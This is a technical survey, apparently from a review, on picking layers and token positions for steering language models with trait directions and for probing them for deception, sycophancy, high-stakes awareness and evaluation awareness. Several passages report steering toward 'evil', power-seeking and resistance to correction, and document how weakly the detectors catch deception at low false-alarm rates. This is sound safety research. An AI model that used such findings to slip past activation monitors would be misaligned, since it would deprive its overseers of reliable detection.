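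A layer number doesn't fully specify where to steer. The residual stream changes after the attention part and again after the MLP, and a researcher can add the vector at either point. Some software also counts the token embeddings as layer 0, so "layer 20" can mean either of two neighbouring layers, and it is easy to extract the vector at one and steer at the other by mistake.

### Scaling the vector to the layer

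Using the same raw coefficients at every layer makes the comparison between layers uneven. Activations usually grow longer with depth because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the length of the trait direction also changes between layers. A normalisation step rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP sublayer, so the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation it is added to.

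Billa added small random pushes to Gemma 2 2B's activations on arithmetic prompts and measured how much the final token scores changed. To make the pushes comparable, Billa made each one 1% as long as the activation at its layer. Per unit of length, a push at layer 18 changed the scores 2.5 times as much as one at layer 24. Longer activations at layer 24 could explain part of this difference, but a push there also has fewer layers left to amplify it.

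The remedy is to express the size of the added vector as a fraction of the layer's average activation length:

h(steered) = h + c · m(l) · v(l) / |v(l)|

Here m(l) is the average length of the activations at layer l, and c is the chosen fraction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this scaling to compare training snapshots, and it works equally well for comparing layers.

The following table uses invented lengths for three layers. Each percentage is the length of the added vector relative to the average activation.

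| Layer | Average activation length | Direction length | Raw direction × 2 | Length-1 direction × 20 | Scaled, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 8 (20%) | 20 (50%) | 8 (20%) |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 40 (40%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 30 | 250 | 25 | 50 (20%) | 20 (8%) | 50 (20%) |

With a raw coefficient of 2, layer 20 gets twice the relative push of the other layers. That alone could make it look like the best layer, or the worst if the push makes the text incoherent. Giving every direction a length of 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the same multiplier then pushes hard at layer 10 and barely at all at layer 30. Setting c = 0.2 makes the relative push the same at every layer, which is equivalent to raw coefficients of 2, 1 and 2 at layers 10, 20 and 30.

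Researchers should average activation length over the tokens they will steer, usually those of the answer. The first token of a text often has an extremely long activation, which would inflate the average.

Some layers respond more strongly than others to the same relative push. A sweep should therefore try several values of c at each layer and compare the layers at each layer's best value that leaves the text coherent. Scaling allows the same set of values to be used at every layer. Studies that use raw directions can make their coefficients easier to interpret by reporting both lengths.

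### Where 53 traits peaked

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest of these sweeps, covering 53 traits in two models. In Qwen3-8B, steering most often had its largest effect at layer 20, and next most often at layer 25. In gpt-oss-20b, the effect was most often largest at layer 15. They conclude that no layer is best for every model.

The steering layers in the two models are more similar when measured as a percentage of total depth. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so layers 20 and 25 are 56% and 69% of the way through. Layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers is 63% of the way through. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but a search in another model could reasonably start between half and three-quarters of the way through.

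The exact peaks are less certain because the main grid contained only layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, plus 30 and 35 for some traits. A peak at layer 20 could therefore be at 18 or 22. Zeng and colleagues used a finer grid, including every layer from 10 to 20, for the "evil" direction that they transferred to gpt-oss-20b from a fine-tuned variant. The highest evil score was 61.6 out of 100, at layer 14.

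They also multiplied the raw directions by the same coefficients, up to 2.5, at every layer, and measured steering gain by trait score alone. Some layers may have done better because steering changed their activations by a larger proportion, and the ranking might change if it included coherence. Still, the best layers clustered tightly enough that the researchers used layer 20 for all later trait-pair experiments in Qwen3-8B.

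Even this coarse grid took a lot of computing time. Five layers and six coefficients, including zero, gave 30 settings, normally with 200 answers each. A sweep of one trait averaged 9.6 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 12.6 hours on one H200 for gpt-oss-20b. At those rates, sweeping 53 traits in both models would take almost 1,200 GPU-hours. Testing all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would take about 69 hours per trait if the time grew in proportion to the number of layers.

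Shorter answers make a sweep much faster. When Zeng and colleagues capped the length of gpt-oss-20b's answers to fit them into an H100's memory, a sweep took 3.0 hours. However, short answers can end before a loss of coherence appears.

Some traits may not need a sweep. Zeng and colleagues propose first scoring unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions and skipping the sweep if the trait already averages at least 70 out of 100. Labels from this check matched those from the full sweep for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The check would have avoided 40% and 56% of the sweeps, respectively.

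### Ranking layers by separation

The activations used to make the directions can also help to narrow the search. At each layer, the researcher projects every trait-showing and contrasting example onto that layer's direction and measures how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread. This is the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean p⁺ − mean p⁻| / √((var p⁺ + var p⁻) / 2)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the projections of the trait-showing and contrasting examples, and var is their variance. If the group means are 10 and 4 and both groups have a standard deviation of 2, then d′ is 3. Multiplying all the activations by ten would increase the gap between the means from 6 to 60 but leave d′ at 3, so we can use d′, but not the raw gap, to compare layers whose activations differ in length.

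Braun used d′ to predict which behaviours would be easy to steer at a fixed layer. Hundia and colleagues used it to rank the layers for a single behaviour. They steered at the layer with the highest d′, or at each of the three highest, and compared the result with the best layer from their full sweep. Their measure was the share of the possible improvement that they recovered:

(score at the selected layer − unsteered score) / (score at the best layer − unsteered score)

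The table gives the median share across five behaviours and three models. Using only the top layer takes five steered runs, one for each coefficient. Trying the top three layers and choosing between them on validation questions takes 15 runs, and the full sweep takes 110.

| Test and source of the direction | Highest-d′ layer | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
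| Open-ended, response average | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last response token | 33% | 90% |

Some results were much worse than the median. In multiple choice, the three top-ranked layers fell furthest short of the best layer on hallucination. They raised Llama's score from 0.36 to 0.66, while the best layer reached 0.80. For Gemma, they raised it from 0.32 to 0.76, while the best layer reached 0.96. On sycophancy, they lowered Llama's score from 0.86 to 0.82, although even the best layer raised it only to 0.88.

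With the response average, the top three layers fell short mainly on survival instinct, where they raised Llama's score from 0.23 to 0.50, about half of the improvement at the best layer (0.76). With the last prompt token, the largest shortfall was for hallucination in Llama, which scored 0.60 compared with 0.97 at the best layer. With the last response token, Qwen scored well below its best layer on corrigibility (0.60 compared with 0.93), hallucination (0.19 compared with 0.48) and sycophancy (0.52 compared with 0.84).

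These results are good evidence for using d′ to shortlist layers, but weaker evidence that it beats a simple rule such as always using a middle layer. Hundia and colleagues compared d′ with the full sweep, not with such a rule. If many layers work almost equally well, a fixed middle layer might also recover most of the improvement.

They also left out layers below 10, because earlier studies had found that very early and very late layers steer weakly. Their test therefore doesn't cover the layers where good separation is most likely to mislead, as it did in Billa's experiment. Until someone tests d′ there, applying it only to the middle and later layers is safer, as is steering at the three layers with the highest d′ before choosing one.

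### Directions from very early layers

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* illustrates the risk of using a separation score to choose among all layers. The study tried to make models more open about what drove their answers. The researchers put a misleading cue in each question and trained a classifier at every layer to predict whether the model's written reasoning would mention it. They steered at the layer whose classifier had the highest AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

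These classifiers were unreliable. Each had thousands of inputs, but many had fewer than 300 training examples, so they fitted the training data perfectly. On new questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, the best layers had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. When dozens of layers have noisy scores, the highest score may be mostly due to luck. The selected layers ranged from 1 to 41, and across the GPQA cues, layers with higher AUROCs didn't steer better. The researchers call this selection rule weak.

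In Gemma 3 12B, directions from very early layers did not align with those from later layers. Directions for three different cues, from layers 12, 15 and 41, had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the direction for the fourth cue, from layer 7, had cosines of −0.20 to −0.13 with those three. The researchers also compared directions for a single cue made from different sets of questions. Those from layers 10, 15 and 27 had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, but only 0.04 to 0.17 with the one from layer 3.

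The smaller models don't show such a clear split. In Qwen-3.5 9B, one direction from layer 3 agreed moderately well with directions from layers 9 and 16. In Gemma 3 4B, two directions from layers 15 and 33 were nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.84, although neither layer was early.

The researchers also made directions from templated answers and compared them at one middle layer per model. The average cosine between different cues' directions was then 0.71 to 0.88 in all three models. Using a common layer probably explains some of this agreement, but the templates' shared wording would also make the directions more alike.

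A direction that doesn't align with those at later layers may still steer the model. The layer-3 direction in Gemma 3 12B came from questions in BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but steering with it also made the model mention the cue more often on MMLU. Later layers may have turned it into a direction that affects the output. The size of the push may have helped too, because the researchers used length-1 directions with the same coefficients at every layer. If activations are much shorter at layer 3 than at layer 15, the same push was much larger relative to the activations at layer 3.

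### Predicting the layer from next-token scores

Billa proposes choosing the layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Billa scores each layer by the share of prompts for which that token is the correct answer. The method needs no training or steering, and Billa estimates that it takes about one-thirtieth of the compute needed to search through a 32-layer model.

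Billa tested the method on arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. In Gemma 2 2B, the score was zero up to layer 15 for all five, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. For all but geography, steering at the layer with the highest score achieved at least 99.7% of the effect at the best layer. For geography, the method selected layer 25, where steering achieved only 0.1% of the effect at the best layer, 22.

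Across layers and tasks, the score and the steering effect had a correlation of 0.78, partly because both increase with depth. After Billa controlled for depth, the partial correlation was 0.51, so the score provides useful information beyond the general advice to steer at later layers.

This method is hard to use for traits mainly because each prompt needs a single correct token. Hundia and colleagues object that behaviours such as sycophancy and corrigibility have no such token, and neither does open-ended writing. Billa suggests scoring the first token of a longer answer, or the total probability of a set of tokens that fit the concept, but leaves systematic tests of both for later work.

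Even with suitable tokens, the method might point to layers that are too late for steering. In the four transformer models that Billa examined, the scores stayed at zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers. In Zeng and colleagues' sweep, traits most often peaked 56% to 69% of the way through the model. A trait may need to be added before the logit lens can detect it in the next token, so that enough layers remain to turn it into different arguments and wording.

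### A different layer for each input

A sweep finds the layer that works best on average, which may not be the best one for a particular question. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour. For each question, it measured how steeply the model's preference between the two answers changed as the steering coefficient rose from −1.5 to 1.5.

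The best layer for an individual question was, on average, 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B (32 layers) and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B (40 layers). Using the best layer for each question increased the steering effect by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are upper limits, because finding the best layer requires trying every layer on the same question and checking the results against the known answer.

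To choose the layer in advance, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from the text of the question. Using the predicted layers gave gains over a fixed layer of about 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. The share of questions that steering moved in the right direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen. The method also increased the average effect on two open-ended datasets, about truthfulness and safety. This effect was again measured by how steering changed the probabilities of desirable and undesirable responses, so it doesn't show how a judge would score text written by the steered model.

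This approach still requires a sweep, because the network learns from questions on which the researchers have already tried every layer. It would also be harder to train for traits that a judge scores in freely written answers. The score for one answer varies with the model's random choice of words, so many layers would be wrongly labelled "best" in the training data. Using the slope as the measure also favours layers with longer directions when the coefficients are equal.

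*SYNC* chooses the layers again at every token when a user wants several traits at once. It measures the cosine between the current activations and each trait's direction at every layer, averages it over the last 32 tokens, and subtracts a longer-running average. It then assigns each trait to the layer where this value stands out most from the other traits' values. In an example from unsteered Llama 3.1 8B, the layers selected for power-seeking and for resistance to correction were far apart and changed as the model wrote.

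In tests on two models, *SYNC* steered more strongly than two fixed-layer methods in 21 of 28 comparisons, and the advantage over both was statistically significant in 15. The choice of layer may not explain all of this advantage, because *SYNC* also adds an average of the trait directions at every layer while the model reads the prompt, which could strengthen the effect. A high cosine shows that an activation already points towards a trait, but doesn't show that adding the direction at that layer will work best.

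### Steering attention heads instead of the whole stream

The residual stream mixes the trait with much other information, so Izawa and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that add the trait to it. They first steered the output of each attention and MLP part before it joined the stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, only the attention part of layer 20 had a substantial effect for most traits, while for hallucination it was the attention part of layer 19. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was the attention part of layer 14. For most traits, the direction turned at this attention part.

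An attention part consists of several heads whose outputs are added together. Izawa and colleagues computed a trait direction for each head's output and took its dot product with the direction for the whole attention part. A large value means the head contributes a lot to the trait direction. In both models, the same three heads had high values for all six traits, and the researchers call them style modulation heads.

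To test whether these heads matter, the researchers prompted Qwen to show a trait and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores changed little. Removing random heads caused no such drop in trait scores.

They then compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream and the whole attention output. To combine trait and coherence in one number, they averaged the highest trait scores achievable while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For adding humour to Qwen's answers, this score was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the MLP, 29.6 after attention, and 60.7 when they steered only the three heads. They tested both adding and suppressing each of six traits, and steering the heads did best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were strengthening evil, sycophancy and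 hallucination, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better.

The three heads are specific to each model, and larger models may not have such a compact set. Izawa and colleagues found style modulation heads in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The trait directions in Gemma also turned sharply more than once, so finding a single turn would not have been enough to choose a layer.

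## Choosing settings for monitoring rather than steering

The settings that make a direction good at steering may not make it good at monitoring. Monitoring covers three tasks: predicting a trait before the model answers, detecting it in a finished answer, and ranking training examples by how likely they are to instil the trait. The researcher has different tokens to read in each task.

### The tokens available for each task

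To predict a trait before the model replies, a researcher can read only the system prompt, the conversation so far and the template tokens that open the reply. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts whether a model will solve a problem, tries the last few template tokens at each layer and picks the best combination of token and layer by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest).

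Early predictions are weak if the trait takes shape while the model writes. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes at the last prompt token of four models predicted sycophancy with only 55% to 68% accuracy. Accuracy was 8 to 18 points higher at the end of a reasoning sentence that pushed the model towards agreeing with the user. But probing later doesn't always help. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would output a special marker. The best position was just before the reasoning began, where the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Deeper in the reasoning, scores fell close to chance on two of them.

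A compromise is to read the start of the answer, while there is still time to stop it. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) evaluates sycophancy probes after the first 5% to 10% of each answer. AUROC alone is not enough to evaluate such a monitor, because it doesn't measure how early the alarm comes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared ways of training alarms for responses that degenerate partway through. The share of failures the alarms warned of varied several-fold, even though their AUROC hardly varied.

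In a longer conversation, a monitor can also use the model's earlier answers. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role-play prompts with ten ordinary questions, then followed each first answer with a harmful request. The first answer's projection onto the Assistant Axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Answers near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so a projection near that end predicted the next answer more reliably than one far from it.

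Once an answer is finished, a monitor can average over all its tokens, the same way the direction was computed. Some detectors still use a single token. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detecting hallucinations before the answer begins from detecting them at the second-last token, after the model has processed the answer.

Training examples also contain finished answers, but the model usually didn't write them. It reads them, normally without the elicitation prompt that was in its context when it wrote the answers used to compute the direction. The researcher can also have the model answer the same training prompt and compare its answer with the one in the training example.

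### Reading a direction where it was not made

A direction made at one position can give misleading scores at another. If the trait shifts activations by a vector u at the new position, the projection onto the old direction changes by |u| cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and the old direction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that in one model, Granite, the single-turn and multi-turn directions for requests with missing information were 81.2 degrees apart. At that angle, the old direction captures only about 15% of the shift. The transferred probe still had an AUROC of 0.789, which is possible because a small shift can separate two groups that vary little along the direction. Leaving the model's own replies out of the context reduced the angle to 78.6 degrees and raised the AUROC to 0.829.

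A second problem is that average activations differ between positions, so a threshold set at one position can be useless at another even if the direction still ranks examples correctly. In the earlier toy model, the two groups had average projections of 3.13 and 0.89, so a sensible threshold would be the midpoint, 2.01. If every projection were two units lower at another position, the averages would be 1.13 and −1.11, and the monitor would miss nearly every example of the trait. The AUROC would stay the same because it depends only on the ranking. An offset like this may be why the sign of the projection was unreliable when Hundia and colleagues scored finished answers with directions from the last prompt token.

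The same direction can also represent different things at different token positions. In a small experiment in *Where is the Mind?*, the researchers capped a model's activations while it wrote, so that it stayed in its assistant persona. This hardly changed the readings along the Assistant Axis on the user's tokens. The paper suggests that the axis represents the user on those tokens, rather than the model's current persona. If so, a monitor that averages over a whole conversation would mix the two.

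Position alone can produce a good score. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a predictor that used only how far through the conversation a turn came reached an AUROC of 0.934, so the researchers also compared examples within the same turn. For comparisons between models, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns against counting back a fixed number of tokens from the end of the prompt, because chat templates differ in length. Counting from a named template marker is safer.

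A probe also needs to be trained and applied at matching layers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* trained a probe on the first 20% of layers and applied it to the last 40%. The probe was wrong about 86% of the time in both Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B, far worse than guessing. A change of persona can also weaken a probe, even when the layer and token position stay the same.

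### Five detectors for three behaviours

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both as detectors and as steering vectors. The directions were for deception, sycophancy, and awareness that a situation is high-stakes.

The deception dataset has 306 true facts, each with its last five words cut off, placed after a system prompt that calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. The answer tokens are the same under both prompts, as in Nadaf's experiment. The dataset for high-stakes awareness has 1,500 user messages about serious situations and 1,500 about minor ones. In the sycophancy dataset, a professor states a belief, and the reply either repeats a false belief or gives the truth. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the reply agrees, so agreement alone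 doesn't mark sycophancy.

The researchers computed directions in two ways, as the difference of means and as the weights of a logistic regression classifier. They used each method with the last token and with the mean over tokens, which made four detectors. The last token is the final one in the text they chose to read, which for sycophancy, for example, is the end of the reply. A fifth detector used attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token as the classifier trains.

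They chose the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC for the mean-pooled difference of means. This was layer 12 of 32 for deception, 20 for high-stakes awareness and 19 for sycophancy. For deception the choice hardly mattered, since the AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20. For each trait, all five detectors used the layer chosen this way, which may have slightly favoured the difference of means.

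Every detector had an AUROC of at least 0.885 on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on. The table shows results on other data. AI Liar places the same answer after different scenarios, which make it either honest or deceptive, while Roleplaying contrasts honest and deceptive answers to the same scenario. The high-stakes test uses real conversations, and the sycophancy test uses claims about arithmetic.

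| Detector | Deception: AI Liar | Deception: Roleplaying | High stakes: conversations | Sycophancy: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

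Logistic regression with mean pooling did best on the high-stakes conversations and on the two deception tests combined. Its lead on deception is uncertain because its confidence interval overlaps with that of the last-token difference of means (0.722 against 0.696). On high-stakes conversations, the three detectors that used every token did better than the two that used only the last. On sycophancy, by contrast, the last-token difference of means did best and the two mean-pooled detectors did worst.

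The choice of test data affected scores more than the choice of detector. Four of the five detectors scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, but none exceeded 0.71 on Roleplaying. AI Liar resembles the training data because in both, only the context makes an answer deceptive, whereas in Roleplaying the deception is in what the answer says.

These AUROCs also overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of the other examples, the best detector caught 7.8% of the deceptive Roleplaying answers, 7.3% of the high-stakes conversations and 20.0% of the sycophantic arithmetic replies. The second-best detector for sycophancy caught only 5.2%, although its AUROC was just 0.03 lower. If a monitor will process thousands of harmless answers for each harmful one, its evaluation should therefore also include the share caught at a fixed low false-alarm rate.

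Bajwa and Poesio's detectors did worse than earlier ones on the same tests, and differences other than model size probably explain much of the gap. On the high-stakes conversations, their detectors scored 0.755, while McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96 with attention pooling. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the earlier detectors did better because they used 70-billion-parameter models. But when McKenzie and colleagues compared model sizes, the same probe improved only from 0.887 at 8 billion parameters to 0.916 at 70 billion.

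### Steering with the same directions

Bajwa and Poesio steered with three of the five directions, the two mean-pooled ones and the attention-pooled one. They left out the last-token directions because each comes from a single token position, whereas their steering changes every token. They scaled the other directions so that a coefficient of 1 covers the gap between the two group averages. They steered five neighbouring layers at once, using layers 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for the other two behaviours.

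Their main measure was the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript shows the behaviour. The model reads a transcript that doesn't show it, and the researchers add the direction only to the transcript's tokens. An effect of 0 means that the answer doesn't change, and 1 means that it shifts, on average, to the answer the model gives for transcripts that do show the behaviour. The table gives the effects at coefficients of 1 and 2.

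| Test | Difference of means | Logistic regression, mean | Logistic regression, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, training kind | 0.30, 1.53 | −0.01, 0.13 | 0.20, 0.56 |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.00, 0.05 | −0.05, −0.09 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.13, 0.35 | −0.02, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.21 |
| High stakes, training kind | 1.54, 1.57 | 0.95, 1.39 | 1.30, 1.54 |
| High stakes, conversations | 0.72, 1.34 | 0.12, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.68 |
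| Sycophancy, training kind | −0.53, 0.68 | 0.03, 0.07 | 0.36, 0.81 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | −0.92, 0.40 | 0.02, near 0 | 0.54, 0.77 |

For deception and high-stakes awareness, the difference of means steered best even though logistic regression detected best. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers, and the trait raises both by 2. Between examples, the first number has a variance of 16 and the second has a variance of 1. The difference of means is (2, 2). The best linear classifier divides each difference by that number's variance, which gives (0.125, 2), so it gives the noisy first number little weight. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, the classifier's AUROC is 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the difference of means. But steering along the classifier's direction barely changes the first number, although the trait raises both equally.

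Two directions can also differ even when they detect about equally well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a medical model's failures into three types, using mean-difference vectors and then classifier weights. The vectors were 51.5% accurate and the weights 51.2%, yet the paper reports cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 for the classifier weights. Detection scores therefore can't show which of two directions to steer with.

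Steering that changed the model's judgement of a transcript mostly didn't change what the model wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly 24 steered answers per setting showed the behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10. On the real conversations, steering with the difference of means had an effect of 1.34 on the model's yes-or-no judgement, but raised the high-stakes score of its written answers only from 1.67 to 2.38. On prompts like the training prompts, it raised the written score from 4.08 to 7.54.

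### Why sycophancy reversed the pattern

The replies in the sycophancy data follow a template, so "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" and "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan" differ only in the final word. Averaging over the reply dilutes that difference with tokens that are the same in both replies, while the last token comes right after the word that differs. Attention pooling can learn which tokens to weight most. In one example, it gave 38% of its weight to the token that repeated the user's answer.

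The same dilution may explain the steering result, since both mean-pooled directions came from averages over the whole template. The last-token difference of means might have steered better than attention pooling, but Bajwa and Poesio did not try it, so the reversal is weak evidence that sycophancy itself needs a different method. This dilution should be much weaker in freely written flattery.

The steering reversal also disappears in the written answers. At a coefficient of 1, the difference of means raised the judge's sycophancy score from about 1 to 9.71 on the kind of prompt used for training and to 9.42 on arithmetic, but coherence fell to 2.88 and 4.17, respectively. At the same coefficient, the attention-pooled direction kept the text coherent but left the sycophancy score at about 1, even though it was better at making the model call a transcript sycophantic.

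There is also some doubt about what the detectors learned. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether they respond to sycophancy or just to repeating the user's claim. A detector of repetition alone would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of other replies that correct the user, and tie with the 29% that rightly agree. Its AUROC would be

0.71 + 0.29 / 2 = 0.855

The best detectors scored about 0.975 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, so they must use more than repetition. But scores on arithmetic were between 0.802 and 0.879. If the arithmetic test has the same share of cases where agreement is correct, the detectors there may have been detecting little more than repetition.

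A detector of factual sycophancy may also miss sycophancy about opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on one kind and tested them on the other. Their AUROC fell by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma 3 12B. Probes trained on both kinds did at least as well on each as probes trained on that kind alone, so including both in the training data is an easy precaution.

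### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

Some methods choose steering layers by how well a direction classifies examples at each layer. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers at every layer where the direction's F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, exceeds 0.7 on the data used to compute the direction. This assumes that steering works well at layers where the trait is easy to detect.

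In Bajwa and Poesio's results, the best reading layer was inside the steering block for deception, but ten layers past its end for high-stakes awareness and nine past its end for sycophancy. Part of this gap may come from how they measured steering. They steered the transcript's tokens and read the answer at a later token, so the effect could reach the answer only through the layers after the steered ones. This favours early layers more than steering a written answer would.

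In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering emotions such as joy, anger and sadness at every layer of three omni-modal models, which handle text, sound and images. To measure reading, they trained probes on sound or images and tested them on text. To measure steering, they added an emotion direction at one layer and had a separate classifier score the emotion in the model's writing. They scaled this direction to a fixed fraction of the activation's length at each layer. The table gives the best layers, with their depth as a fraction of the model in brackets.

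| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best layers for reading range from 0.29 to 1.00 of the model's depth, and the best layers for steering range from 0.48 to 0.74. The correlations are all positive, so layers that were better for reading also tended to be somewhat better for steering. Before running the tests, Wang and colleagues decided to count a model as a mismatch if its correlation was below 0.30 or its best reading and steering layers were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second condition.

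The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold difference in steering, is less informative. Steering Qwen for joy at four layers together raised the joy score by 0.549, compared with 0.021 for layer 27 alone. Layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152, about seven times as much as layer 27. Both ratios are unstable because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, where steering usually has little effect.

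The contrast between the two ranges depends on MiniCPM. Without it, the reading peaks would range only from 0.81 to 1.00, narrower than the range of the steering peaks. In MiniCPM, steering for joy at four layers also had no clear effect (0.022, with a confidence interval that included zero), and a steering peak means little if steering hardly works at any layer. Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the best steering layer from how readable the emotion is and how many layers remain. Their formula was right for Qwen and one layer off for Phi-4, but nine layers off for MiniCPM, even though they fitted its two thresholds separately to each model.

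Speech models give less consistent results. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) used probes to read speakers' sex or gender, age and accent from the activations of three models that transcribe speech. They then steered activations for groups with more transcription errors towards those for groups with fewer. For sex or gender in Whisper, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its best steering benefit was 0.004, and probes worked best at layer 9 while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering.

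The steering benefits were small, however. In 22 follow-up runs with promising or instructive settings, no group's error rate fell by as much as 0.7 percentage points. With effects that small, noise alone could produce a correlation near zero. A probe's score after steering also can't replace measuring the behaviour. In one run with a third model, Wav2Vec2, steering raised the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe classified as women's from 8% to almost 100%, but transcription became slightly worse.

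Neither study tested personality traits, and sycophancy or malice might depend on different layers from an emotion in a short text or a speaker's accent. The mismatch does appear in other models, though. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, so its accuracy couldn't be used to choose a layer, while intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

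Training may affect whether steering works best at the layers where a probe is most accurate. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two diffusion models (which write by refining a whole passage in steps) with the same architecture but different training objectives. In one, a probe was most accurate at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In the other, steering worked best at layers 8 to 10, in line with the probe.

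These results are another reason to use d′ only to shortlist layers for a steering test. The comparison by Hundia and colleagues started at layer 10, so it could hardly have found the early steering blocks that Bajwa and Poesio report. For monitoring, the researcher doesn't need a steering test and can choose the layer where the direction best detects the trait in text similar to what will be monitored.

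### Ranking training examples

Kowal and colleagues connect trait directions to influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example more weight would change a model's behaviour. The usual measure of behaviour is how well the model predicts one particular test answer. Their version, Concept Influence, uses the test answer's projection onto a trait direction v instead:

Concept Influence = g(test) · H⁻¹ g(train)

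Here g(test) measures how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the projection, and g(train) measures how the same change would affect the model's error on the training example. The matrix H corrects for the curvature of the error.

Computing this is slow, so they simplify it. They replace H with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. They do the same with a second matrix, which describes how a change learned from the training example carries over to the test prompt. This leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training error at one layer's activations. They then treat that gradient as roughly proportional to the difference between two activations, one for the training answer and one for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The result is a score that the original persona-vector study had already used:

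Projection Difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Leaving out the model's own answer gives a still simpler score:

Vector Filter = v · a(training answer)

Vector Filter and Projection Difference can rank training examples differently. Suppose one training answer has a dot product of 5 with the direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 4.5, while for another prompt the values are 3 and 0. Vector Filter uses only the training answer's value, so it ranks the first example higher, but training on that example would teach the model little because the model already answers almost that way. Projection Difference subtracts the value for the model's own answer, which gives 0.5 and 3, so it ranks the second example higher.

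Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets that can make a model broadly misaligned: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect maths. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model on the rest and had a judge score it for evil. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the highest-scoring examples greatly reduced the evil score, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on a small, high-scoring subset of the insecure code dataset gave an evil score about ten times as high as training on the whole dataset, which gave a score near 1 out of 100.

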